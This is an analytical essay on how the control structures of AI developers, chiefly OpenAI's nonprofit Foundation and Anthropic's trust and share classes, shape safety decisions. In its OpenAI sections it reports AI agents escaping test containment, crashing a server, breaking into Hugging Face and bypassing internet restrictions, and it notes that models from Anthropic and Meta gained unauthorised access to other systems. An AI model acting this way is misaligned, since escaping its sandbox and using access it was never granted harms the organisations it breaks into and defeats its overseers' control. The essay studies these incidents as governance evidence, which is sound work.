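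Meta had a fuller safety framework, but no way to audit compliance with it. The reviewers also criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which weakens the informal control its employees might otherwise have.

The risk assessment grades matter more here than the overall scores, because they cover the testing that a company in a hurry would cut. Google and the companies overseen by the trust and the foundation all earned a C+ in that area. A mission guardian may have made Anthropic more open and better at writing rules without making it test more thoroughly than Google does.

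Developers under different kinds of control have published safety reports late or not at all, a shortcut that outsiders can see. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July without one and published a short report the following month. OpenAI, under nonprofit control, also released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.

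The index is also a poor measure of shortcuts for other reasons. It relies mainly on what companies publish, and the institute says it cannot verify their claims. A developer that wrote a good framework and quietly ignored it could still score well. Companies also get credit for endorsing a public statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own survey. xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. One of the indicators is the company's structure, so using the overall score to judge structures is partly circular. However, averaging the letter grades for the five areas that don't include this indicator gives the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie.

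### Why the scores cannot isolate the effect of control

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of control from the effects of their other differences. If control had no effect and the five American-owned developers finished in random order, the two with mission guardians would still take the top two places one time in ten. Adding the Chinese and French companies lowers that chance to one in 36, but those companies also operate under different laws, have less money and, in some cases, have no published safety framework.

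Even a pattern too strong to be chance would not show that control caused it. Anthropic's founders worried about AI risk before they started the company, and that worry probably explains both its trust and its testing. A founder who thinks the danger is exaggerated is unlikely to create a mission guardian. If xAI adopted the same trust tomorrow, its staff, habits and chief executive would be the same as today.

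Scores also vary widely among companies under the same kind of control. Google scored 0.69 points higher than Meta, although founders hold extra votes at both, while OpenAI scored only 0.27 points higher than Google. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 indexes, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Zuckerberg and Musk were in charge throughout, so a change of control cannot explain either move. The missing survey or the two indicators that the institute added may explain some of the movement.

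Plain investor control is the hardest to judge because no leading American developer has it. Mistral and Z.ai come closest and score badly, but both are much smaller than Google, and the panel thought Z.ai's rating mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Comparing them with Anthropic is very weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if ordinary investors took it over.

Better evidence would come from counting how often one developer shortened a test or overrode a safety reviewer before and after a change of control. Outsiders cannot do this today because companies rarely publish such decisions. An auditor with access to several developers' internal records could do so, but would need to adjust for how dangerous each model was and how close rivals were.

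### Does competition matter more than control?

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to stop on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, and some of them cited what competitors might do. They answer to a trust, a foundation, a parent company and a founder, respectively, which suggests that the type of control does not explain the change. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote for the Future of Life Institute that "the capabilities race has become more extreme".

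Bostrom, like Fried and Reiter, warns that rivals may take whatever profit a careful company gives up. Restraint can then make the world less safe. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and the risk each creates is proportional to its share. If the careful one served the whole market, it would have a 1% chance of causing an accident; the careless one would have a 3% chance. The total risk is 2%. The careful developer now delays its model to test it longer, which halves its whole-market risk to 0.5%, but some customers leave.

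| Careful developer's share after the delay | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75% |
| 40% | 2.00% |
| 30% | 2.25% |

If the careful developer loses more than ten percentage points of market share, its extra testing makes an accident more likely. This is true whether its board is altruistic, profit-seeking or elected by staff.

The argument depends on customers leaving quickly and on the rival being much less careful, and executives have an obvious motive to exaggerate it. A short delay may lose few customers, and business customers may prefer a better-tested model. For the most dangerous systems, risk may depend less on market share than on who first builds a model with a new ability. In that case, a delay by the leader gives everyone more time, unless a rival is close behind. Rivals also hurry partly because the leader does, so a slower leader may slow them too. Anyone who uses the argument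 to defend a particular shortcut should have to say which rival would gain, how many customers it would take and why its model would be less safe.

Who holds the votes still matters under competition. Two boards facing the same competitive pressure can disagree about whether a week's delay is worth losing 1% of market share. Control probably matters most where taking care would only slightly weaken a developer's competitive position, as with publishing a safety report on time, and least where the developer could lose its place among the leaders by delaying.

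Developers could escape the problem by promising to slow down if others do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind support that idea in principle, but the institute noted that each wanted well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could check. None of them offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

A more precise promise might work like Meta's settlement. Meta has to make the first changes whatever its rivals do, but its default daily limit for minors drops from two hours to one only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar rules. About $5.3 billion of the payment also depends on TikTok and YouTube taking similar steps. A developer could similarly promise a minimum testing period, and a longer one once named rivals had matched it.

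Governments can impose the same delay on every developer. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 American officials asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 while they assessed it, and that they had earlier restricted two Anthropic models because of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. These interventions did not depend on who elected either company's board, but they applied only to particular models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the index as a sign that voluntary promises were eroding before governments had built anything lasting to replace them.

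The people who hold the votes could still influence whether a developer supports common rules. A fund that owns every developer gains little from the race and should welcome such rules. Employees at the leading developer might welcome them too, since slowing everyone down could preserve the company's lead and the value of their stock. Employees at a company in third place, with most of their wealth in its shares, would have a reason to vote for catching up before supporting the rules.

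## Does nonprofit control hold against commercial pressure?

OpenAI is the main test of nonprofit control, because its need for money nearly ended that control. In late 2024, investors gave OpenAI $6.6 billion that would convert to debt unless it became a more conventional business without caps on profits, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. SoftBank led a $40 billion round the following spring, and OpenAI could have lost up to $10 billion of it if it did not restructure by the end of 2025.

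### The fight over the restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have left the nonprofit to run charitable programmes. "Not for Private Gain", an open letter of April 2025, urged two attorneys general to stop the plan. It argued that the plan would subvert OpenAI's charitable purpose and that "no sale price can compensate for loss of control". Nobel laureates and law professors supported the letter, as well as former employees. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, added that its leaders had told staff the company's duty to humanity was legally binding.

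An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the new structure would resemble those of rivals such as Anthropic and xAI, and that the nonprofit would be stronger, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Ex-OpenAI staffers urge states not to approve ChatGPT maker's restructuring effort*. This did not answer the main objection, because a nonprofit can grow richer while losing control of the company. The comparison was also odd, since a trust chooses most of Anthropic's board and Elon Musk controls xAI.

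The final deal kept the nonprofit in control but removed the caps on profits. The campaigners behind the letter now publish as Not For Private Gain (2026). They consider the deal a major loss for the public but think the nonprofit kept its most important responsibility, safety.

### What the agreements require

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds the company's Class N shares. As long as it keeps these shares, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or its main assets, change its mission, or issue most kinds of new stock that carry votes for directors.

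On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, rather than balancing interests as directors of a public benefit corporation usually do. They must therefore ignore what a delay would cost the stockholders.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and the company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions that concern safety. The committee can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even when the release falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. This power goes further than the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which OpenAI had not updated to include it by September 2026. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive any safety information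 the directors get.

The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the agreement gives the attorney general no veto. An attorney general who objected would have to rely on the state's general powers over charities. OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions it counts as matters of safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

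The restructuring also made the Foundation very rich. At the end of 2025, it held a 26% stake worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). These holdings make it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

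This wealth gives the nonprofit its own reason to hurry. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, or 14 times the minimum it planned to spend in 2026. A director could sincerely believe that this money would save more lives than another month of testing. The agreement appears to forbid that reasoning, because the Foundation is a stockholder, but it would be hard to prove that a director had reasoned that way.

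### Who sits on the two boards?

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI. They therefore supervise decisions they helped make. Altman is the only employee among them.

The Foundation changed its board twice in 2026. In July it added two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY, who joined both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Both banks are OpenAI customers featured on its website. Their chief executives may want new models quickly, although banks also have a lot to lose from cyberattacks that use AI.

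In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop a central method for training language models at OpenAI before leaving in 2021. He joined only the Foundation's board, as had its chair of safety, Zico Kolter. The agreements required a second such director by late October. Christiano also joined the safety committee, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. Christiano wrote that he saw a significant near-term risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and that OpenAI was not on course to reduce it to an acceptable level.

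The Foundation has been slower to hire people who could help the committee. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reported that it had recruited heads for its grant programmes in health and AI resilience, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff who work on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

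### Has the committee used its powers?

When OpenAI's restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The directors had tried to do so in 2023 by dismissing Altman, but he returned within five days.

Kolter gave better evidence of control when he testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said that management had not resisted. He did not say how long the delays lasted or why they happened, so they could have been anything from a few days of paperwork to a serious dispute.

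The committee's role in OpenAI's worst safety failure is unknown. On June 27, 2026, staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed such tests three days later. The agents then found another way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The system that should have monitored the models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

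Resuming after three days was an unsafe shortcut if staff skipped a fuller investigation to save time. Not For Private Gain, which reconstructed these events, could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so containment failed under other control structures too.

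In early September, OpenAI released Astra, which it had placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. The company had promised to update its framework before a model reached that level, but had not. It added safeguards for Astra as it went along, including isolated testing and tighter limits on network access. The committee could have delayed the release until the new rules were ready, but allowed it to go ahead.

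### Who ordered the 2026 pauses?

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until August 28. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the tighter security rules caused significant costs and delays to research.

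The next pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company resumed at the start of October and cut off live internet access for its most advanced training runs.

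OpenAI has not said who ordered either pause, or whether the Foundation or its committee was involved. In its statement on the September pause, the company wrote only that "we" decided. In remarks reported in EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman presented the August pause as the company's own step. In November OpenAI wrote that its internal advisory group "may" review safety decisions and that the committee may oversee them, but not whether either had done so for these pauses. OpenAI's leaders probably ordered both pauses, because the Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to them, though the committee may have pressed for the pauses in private.

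The pauses show that a company under nonprofit control will sometimes accept an expensive delay, but they are weak evidence that the nonprofit caused the delay. The Preparedness Framework already committed OpenAI to pause development when a model reached the Critical level, and the company had just suffered a very public breach. A founder with full control might have done the same to protect the company's reputation. The committee's minutes could settle this if they recorded who proposed each pause and whether anyone opposed it.

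### Do mission guardians have too little power?

OpenAI's restructuring partly supports Weiss's argument that guardians with every formal power can still give way to the people who control the money. OpenAI's investors could not vote for directors, but they got the profit caps removed by making their funding conditional on it.

Investors did not win control of the board because state attorneys general prevented it. Employees who held votes could not count on the same help, since attorneys general have a duty to protect charitable assets but no similar duty to protect employees' voting rights.

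Weiss would regret the loss of the profit caps less than the campaigners do. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to the technology or to find customers for their own products, and a cap on profits doesn't limit those benefits. Weiss also thinks that capped investors may care less about safety work that pays off only in the long run, since they can't collect the full reward. That is plausible for investments in a company's future reputation. But a cap should discourage rushing any single release, because people who have already reached it gain nothing more from a higher share price and can still lose from an accident.

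Weiss also objects that unusual structures scare away money and talent. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI two months after the restructuring, so the Foundation's control did not deter the largest investor. But OpenAI was already a leader, and a new company might find it harder to raise money under such control.

A stock market listing would put OpenAI's structure under pressure again. Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure depressed its share price.

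Weiss's doubts about guardians' expertise apply less to OpenAI's safety committee, because Kolter is a professor of machine learning and Christiano has worked on the training methods that OpenAI uses. But both are part-time directors supervising a company of several thousand people.

### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but worry more that they may do too much. Because a guardian answers to nobody and has no financial reason to pursue the mission well, they could harm both investors and the mission, which the paper calls "double trouble". Its main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker known for its progressive politics.

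The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to let it keep a separate board. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, controlled that board and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

In July 2021, the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced against Unilever's wishes that the brand would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, saying that sales there were inconsistent with its social mission. Opponents organised boycotts, several American states sold their Unilever investments, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, according to Gioino. Other events contributed to the longer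 fall, including investors' bad reaction in January 2022 to Unilever's attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

Later in 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had therefore helped cause the outcome they wanted to prevent. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in 2023.

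| | Ben & Jerry's, 2021 | OpenAI, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What the guardians controlled | Social mission and brand | The whole business |
| Who defeated them | Unilever | Staff, executives and Microsoft |
| Cost to investors | Billions of dollars in market value, partly for other reasons | Risk of losing everything, but no lasting loss |
| Effect on the mission | Sales in Israel became permanent | Altman returned, and some safety-minded researchers later left |

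### How good is the comparison?

Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override investors for a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's investors can remove its guardians, so only the other two companies have fully protected guardians, and both had a crisis. If only half of such companies ever had a crisis, two chosen at random would still both have one a quarter of the time. The two arrangements lasted about 32 years in total, or 16 years per crisis, counting Ben & Jerry's until the spin-off and OpenAI since 2019.

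Fried and Reiter also define their sample narrowly. It excludes Bosch and Patagonia, which are controlled by mission bodies but have no outside investors of the relevant kind. Novo Nordisk and Hershey do have such investors, but Fried and Reiter leave them out because the missions of their controlling foundation and trust fit well with profit. Leaving these two out is reasonable, since OpenAI's conflict between mission and profit is much sharper, but it means the sample contains only the arrangements most likely to break down.

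Guardians' successes are also harder to see than their failures. The press covers a boycott, but a director who persuades a chief executive to test a model for another week usually does so in private. The public learned about the delays Kolter requested because he testified in Musk's lawsuit.

The evidence of harm to the mission is stronger for Ben & Jerry's than for OpenAI. Fried and Reiter write only that OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". Some of the researchers who left had been unhappy with Altman before his dismissal and might have left anyway. Fried has also disclosed serving as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

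Losses to investors matter less to the public in AI than they did at Ben & Jerry's. The company's ice cream posed no physical danger, so the directors' decision could not have prevented an accident. If a guardian at OpenAI stopped a model that would have helped criminals attack hospitals, the public could be better off even if investors lost billions. Fried and Reiter accept this possibility and say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for society overall.

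In both crises, the guardians tried to do more than they had the power to do. Unilever controlled the operations that Ben & Jerry's directors needed, and OpenAI's directors could not run the company without its staff. The cases therefore support Weiss's argument about informal power as much as they support the fear of reckless guardians. If the directors could have enforced their decisions, investors might have suffered more, but the mission might not have failed.

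Directors elected by employees would have a different weakness. They would answer to people who would lose money, and perhaps their jobs, if the company collapsed. That would make them less likely to risk destroying the company for a principle, but it might also make them slower to stop a profitable release.

### A nonprofit director and a voting employee

A director without stock gains nothing from a higher share price, so E is zero in the formula for an employee's vote. Even a small personal loss from an accident would then make the director oppose an early release, while the employee with $5 million in stock would need a loss of $22 million. Taken literally, the formula implies that the director would block every model with any risk at all, the excess that Fried and Reiter fear. In practice, OpenAI's directors also have a reason to release useful models, because its mission is to make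 AI benefit people.

Knowledge varies as much within each group as between them. Christiano probably understands a dangerous training method better than most OpenAI employees do, while a bank's chief executive probably understands it less well than a safety tester. But a director has a right to information that an ordinary employee lacks. Kolter must be given the safety papers that go to the company's board, whereas an engineer may never hear about a problem in another team. The tester, however, knows what those papers leave out.

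Management cannot dismiss a Foundation director as it can an employee, but it may influence who becomes one. Fried says that Altman selected the current board, and existing directors choose new ones. A director who owes the seat to the chief executive may be reluctant to confront him, though less so than an engineer who could lose a salary and unvested stock.

Directors also learn less when employees are afraid to speak. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the three researchers, whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, addressed their open letter to the board and its safety committee, among others. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported their claims that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives about their contact with outside groups,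 and that former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns. But if employees believe that working with directors will not protect them, the committee will hear about fewer faults.

The Foundation could reduce its dependence on management without changing who votes. Under the California agreement, the company must lend the Foundation employees free of charge when the Foundation reasonably needs them for the mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. The committee could ask for 20 safety testers and have them report to it directly. These testers would still rely on the company for their pay and stock, so the Foundation might do better to hire some itself, which it could easily afford.

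## How does Anthropic divide votes among a trust, founders, employees and investors?

A trust appoints most of Anthropic's board, and the seven founders have the deciding vote on the rest. By comparison, OpenAI's foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. Anthropic's employees have their own class of shares, which carries a vote on only a few matters. The arrangement took effect in November 2026, when Anthropic listed on the stock market. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). They paid about $93.5 billion for roughly 7% of the company, and they cannot win a vote against the founders.

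### The five share classes

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on general stockholder matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
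| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | None |
| A | Public investors, and founders and staff who own stock | One per share, but together only 49.9% on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None unless the law requires them | Same as Class A |

Classes T and F have one share each. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names Amazon and Google among the holders of Class N shares, which carry no votes. If they sell those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A stock and gain votes. Anthropic also put about 847 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund.

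Partners and lenders can still put pressure on Anthropic, because it needs so much computing capacity. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy capacity at roughly $800 billion. The $131 billion it had before the listing and the roughly $92 billion it raised from the public would together cover less than a third of that.

### Can anyone outvote the founders?

The founders' share gets however many votes it needs to hold 50.1% of the total, according to the account of the final prospectus in Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If all the Class A shares have 1,000 votes between them, the founders' share has 1,004. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the founders' share would have 2,008.

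The founders would win even if every employee and outside investor voted their Class A stock against them. The margin would be wider than 50.1% to 49.9%, because the founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, according to figures in Financial Express. It would widen further because many small investors never vote. If the holders of 30% of the Class A shares didn't vote, the founders' single share would carry 59% of the votes cast.

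Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. Four of the seven can normally direct all of it, though some decisions need a larger majority. So Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't decide alone the way Musk can at SpaceX. But four founders can overrule the other three, the whole staff and every investor combined. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not one of the seven.

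The founders can also fail to reach a majority, for example if one abstains and the others split three to three. The votes of their share are then generally divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, subject to a quorum.

| Founders' position on a proposal | Class A votes in favour | Total in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven oppose it | All except the founders' own | Under 49.9% | Fails |
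| Four oppose it and three support it | All except those of the four | Under 49.9% | Fails |
| Three oppose it, three support it and one abstains | 60% | 60% | Passes |
| Four support it and three oppose it | Only those of the four | Over 50.1% | Passes |

Employees who own Class A stock can affect the result only in the third row, where they would vote as ordinary stockholders with one vote per share.

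### Why the founders wanted the extra votes

The first confidential draft of Anthropic's filing had no founders' share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The trust chose most of the board, and the founders had only the votes attached to their stock. Amodei owned about 2% of the company, according to a report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the founders' share, outside investors could have dominated every general vote after the listing.

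In its filing, quoted by The Straits Times, Anthropic explains the structure by describing its seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that the founders, the trust and the other stockholders may want different things. It warns that the structure could make it harder to force through a merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

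*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to a very small group. Both points are fair, because a fund could not vote out the founders whether it wanted Anthropic to skip a test or to do more testing.

Buyers accepted these terms. On November 17 Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million at $83, not counting any shares the banks had an option to buy. Like SoftBank's investment in OpenAI, the sale is evidence against Weiss's objection that unusual structures scare investors away, though nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company with ordinary votes. Investors are also used to having little say. Lichtenberg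 cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

### When does the founders' share lapse?

The founders' share has no expiry date and lapses only if the group has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Lichtenberg described the share as disappearing at that point. Libnanews adds that another 450 days then pass before Anthropic takes back the share without paying for it. The two periods total about 18 months.

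Before the filing became public, CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* relayed a report that three founders would have to keep a minimum number of shares. The minimum is evidently small, because Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say. At the offer price, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, so the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million.

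Giving away that much could make a founder more careful without reducing their control. If they placed no value on what the charities received, then by the formula for an employee's vote, the personal loss needed to make them vote against the example shortcut would fall from about $89 billion to $1.8 billion.

Once the founders' share is gone, the trust will still choose a majority of the board, and the Class A holders will elect the other directors. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic while they hold the share, and the trust to run it once enough founders have left.

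### The trust's four directors

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when money and safety conflict. On paper, the directors whom the trust elects have that power. The board had seven seats in October 2026, according to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common stockholders had elected Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, to two of them. Preferred stockholders, earlier investors with special rights, had elected Yasmin Razavi to a third. The trust was entitled to fill the other four.

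It had filled only three of them. Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the decision.

| Board | Directors from the trust | Other directors | Who wins if the two groups disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled | 4 | 3 | The trust's directors |
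| One trust seat empty | 3 | 3 | The chief executive's side |
| All seats filled, but one trust director sides with management | 3 | 4 | Management |

For at least four months, then, the trust's directors could not have stopped a release that Amodei and the other two directors supported. The trust could have solved this by filling the vacant seat, as loops urged. If the charter that Anthropic adopted for the listing has the same rule on ties, any future vacancy will have the same effect.

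The trust can also remove a director who refuses to act and appoint one who will. Replacing a director takes longer than a vote, and the trustees first have to know that a release is dangerous. The charter in force in October required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. OpenAI's safety committee has more power over releases because it can halt one itself. Class T doesn't give Anthropic's trustees that power, so they depend on four directors to halt a release.

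### Could stockholders remove the trust?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders was supposed to be able to end the trust's role, but outsiders had trouble finding out how. The charter that loops examined had no clause that let stockholders override the trust. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. Loops concluded that the stockholders' power to end the trust's role must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Loops also noted that a separate, unpublished voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways.

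An earlier version of the charter apparently set thresholds for two ways of changing the trust's powers. According to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated page whose figures may contain errors, one depended on the holders of 75% of the founders' voting common stock, and the other required 85% of all votes. Anyone with just over 15% of the votes could have blocked a change by the second route. The founders owned about a tenth of the company's stock, so they would have needed little help from employees to do this, and outside investors would have found it very hard to remove the trust against the founders' wishes.

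The founders' votes probably prevent investors from ending the trust on their own. If ending it is a general stockholder matter, investors have at most 49.9% of the votes and would need the support of at least four founders. They might still be able to end it alone if the trust agreement counted shares of the company's stock instead of votes.

Mowshowitz, who read the first public version of the filing, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the listing kept the kill switch but moved it from investors to people who work at Anthropic. "Overrule" could mean anything from reversing one decision to ending the trust. The difference matters because trustees can tolerate losing an occasional argument, but they will be much more cautious if they could lose their role altogether.

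OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to get Sam Altman back. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, its staff might be able to reverse the decision by voting, provided most of the founders agreed with them. The trustees would have to consider this before they backed directors who wanted to dismiss him.

### What can employees decide?

Class E is the closest thing to worker voting control at a leading AI developer, but its most important terms are hard to determine. The cover of the November filing does not list the "limited matters" on which employees vote or describe how Anthropic counts their votes.

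Employees do not elect directors through Class E, because the trust elects most directors and the holders of Classes F and A elect the rest. If the founders deadlock, their share follows the Class A vote, so Class E does not break the tie. A vote on a particular release is unlikely to be one of the "limited matters", because boards normally leave such decisions to executives.

That leaves changes to the trust, the one subject on which Mowshowitz's reading gives employees a role. How much power this gives them depends on the details:

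- If the founders need the employees' consent to overrule the trust, employees have a veto. Four founders who wanted to get rid of an inconvenient trustee would first have to persuade the staff.
- If the founders and employees add their votes together, the founders might need only a few employees, and the rest of the staff could not stop them.
- If employees could act without the founders, they would have real power over the people who choose most of the board. Mowshowitz's wording does not suggest this.

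Under the first arrangement, Anthropic would already have worker voting control over a single question. Staff could vote to preserve a safeguard, but only the trust could use it, by appointing directors who might stop a release. Their vote would also fail as a safeguard when it is most needed if they side with the founders, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

How Anthropic counts the votes would matter too. If all of its roughly 5,300 employees took part with one vote each, 2,651 would form a majority. If their votes were instead proportional to the value of their stock, the 598 employees who by one estimate hold at least $100 million each would have at least 26% of the votes, although they are 11% of the staff. Employees with that much stock have more to lose from a trust that delays models. Because Class E shares have no economic value, Anthropic could have given one to each employee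 as easily as it could have tied them to stock.

In October, Anthropic planned to create Class E, the employees' class, "upon the completion" of the offering (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). The November amendment moved this to just before completion. Public investors therefore bought into a company where the class already existed, which will make it harder for them to argue later that Anthropic took something from them to create it.

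### What has the trust done?

The trust's appointments are its clearest public record. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and designed it to elect a gradually growing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and that its appointees now made up a majority of the board.

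The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the trust really elects a majority of the board, and answered "Kinda". The announcement of an earlier director, Chris Liddell, did not mention the trust, and Loops could only infer by elimination that the trust had appointed him. The majority lasted only a few weeks before Kreps resigned, leaving the two sides with equal numbers of directors. A body that means to control a board would normally fill its seats quickly and say whom it had chosen, though none of this shows that the trustees are weak.

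The trustees themselves have changed as well. Four of the five places had occupants in late October:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, joined in June.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the American government on national security, joined in October.

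Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. None of the four trustees is known mainly for AI safety research, although the filing lists AI safety first among the expertise the trust is meant to have. OpenAI's safety committee, with Kolter and Christiano, looks stronger in that respect. However, the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and someone can do that well without being able to evaluate a model. The trustees also have no financial interest in an early release, unlike most of Anthropic's staff. According to loops, they serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors can openly vote them out one by one.

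The trust's effect on safety decisions is much harder to see. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and weakened its commitment to stop on its own if a model became too dangerous. The change does not show what a majority of directors from the trust would do, because they did not become a majority until seven weeks later. A critic could still count it against the trust, which had existed for more than two years when the policy was revised. Once in the majority, the trust's directors had about a month in which they could have restored the old commitment before they lost that majority.

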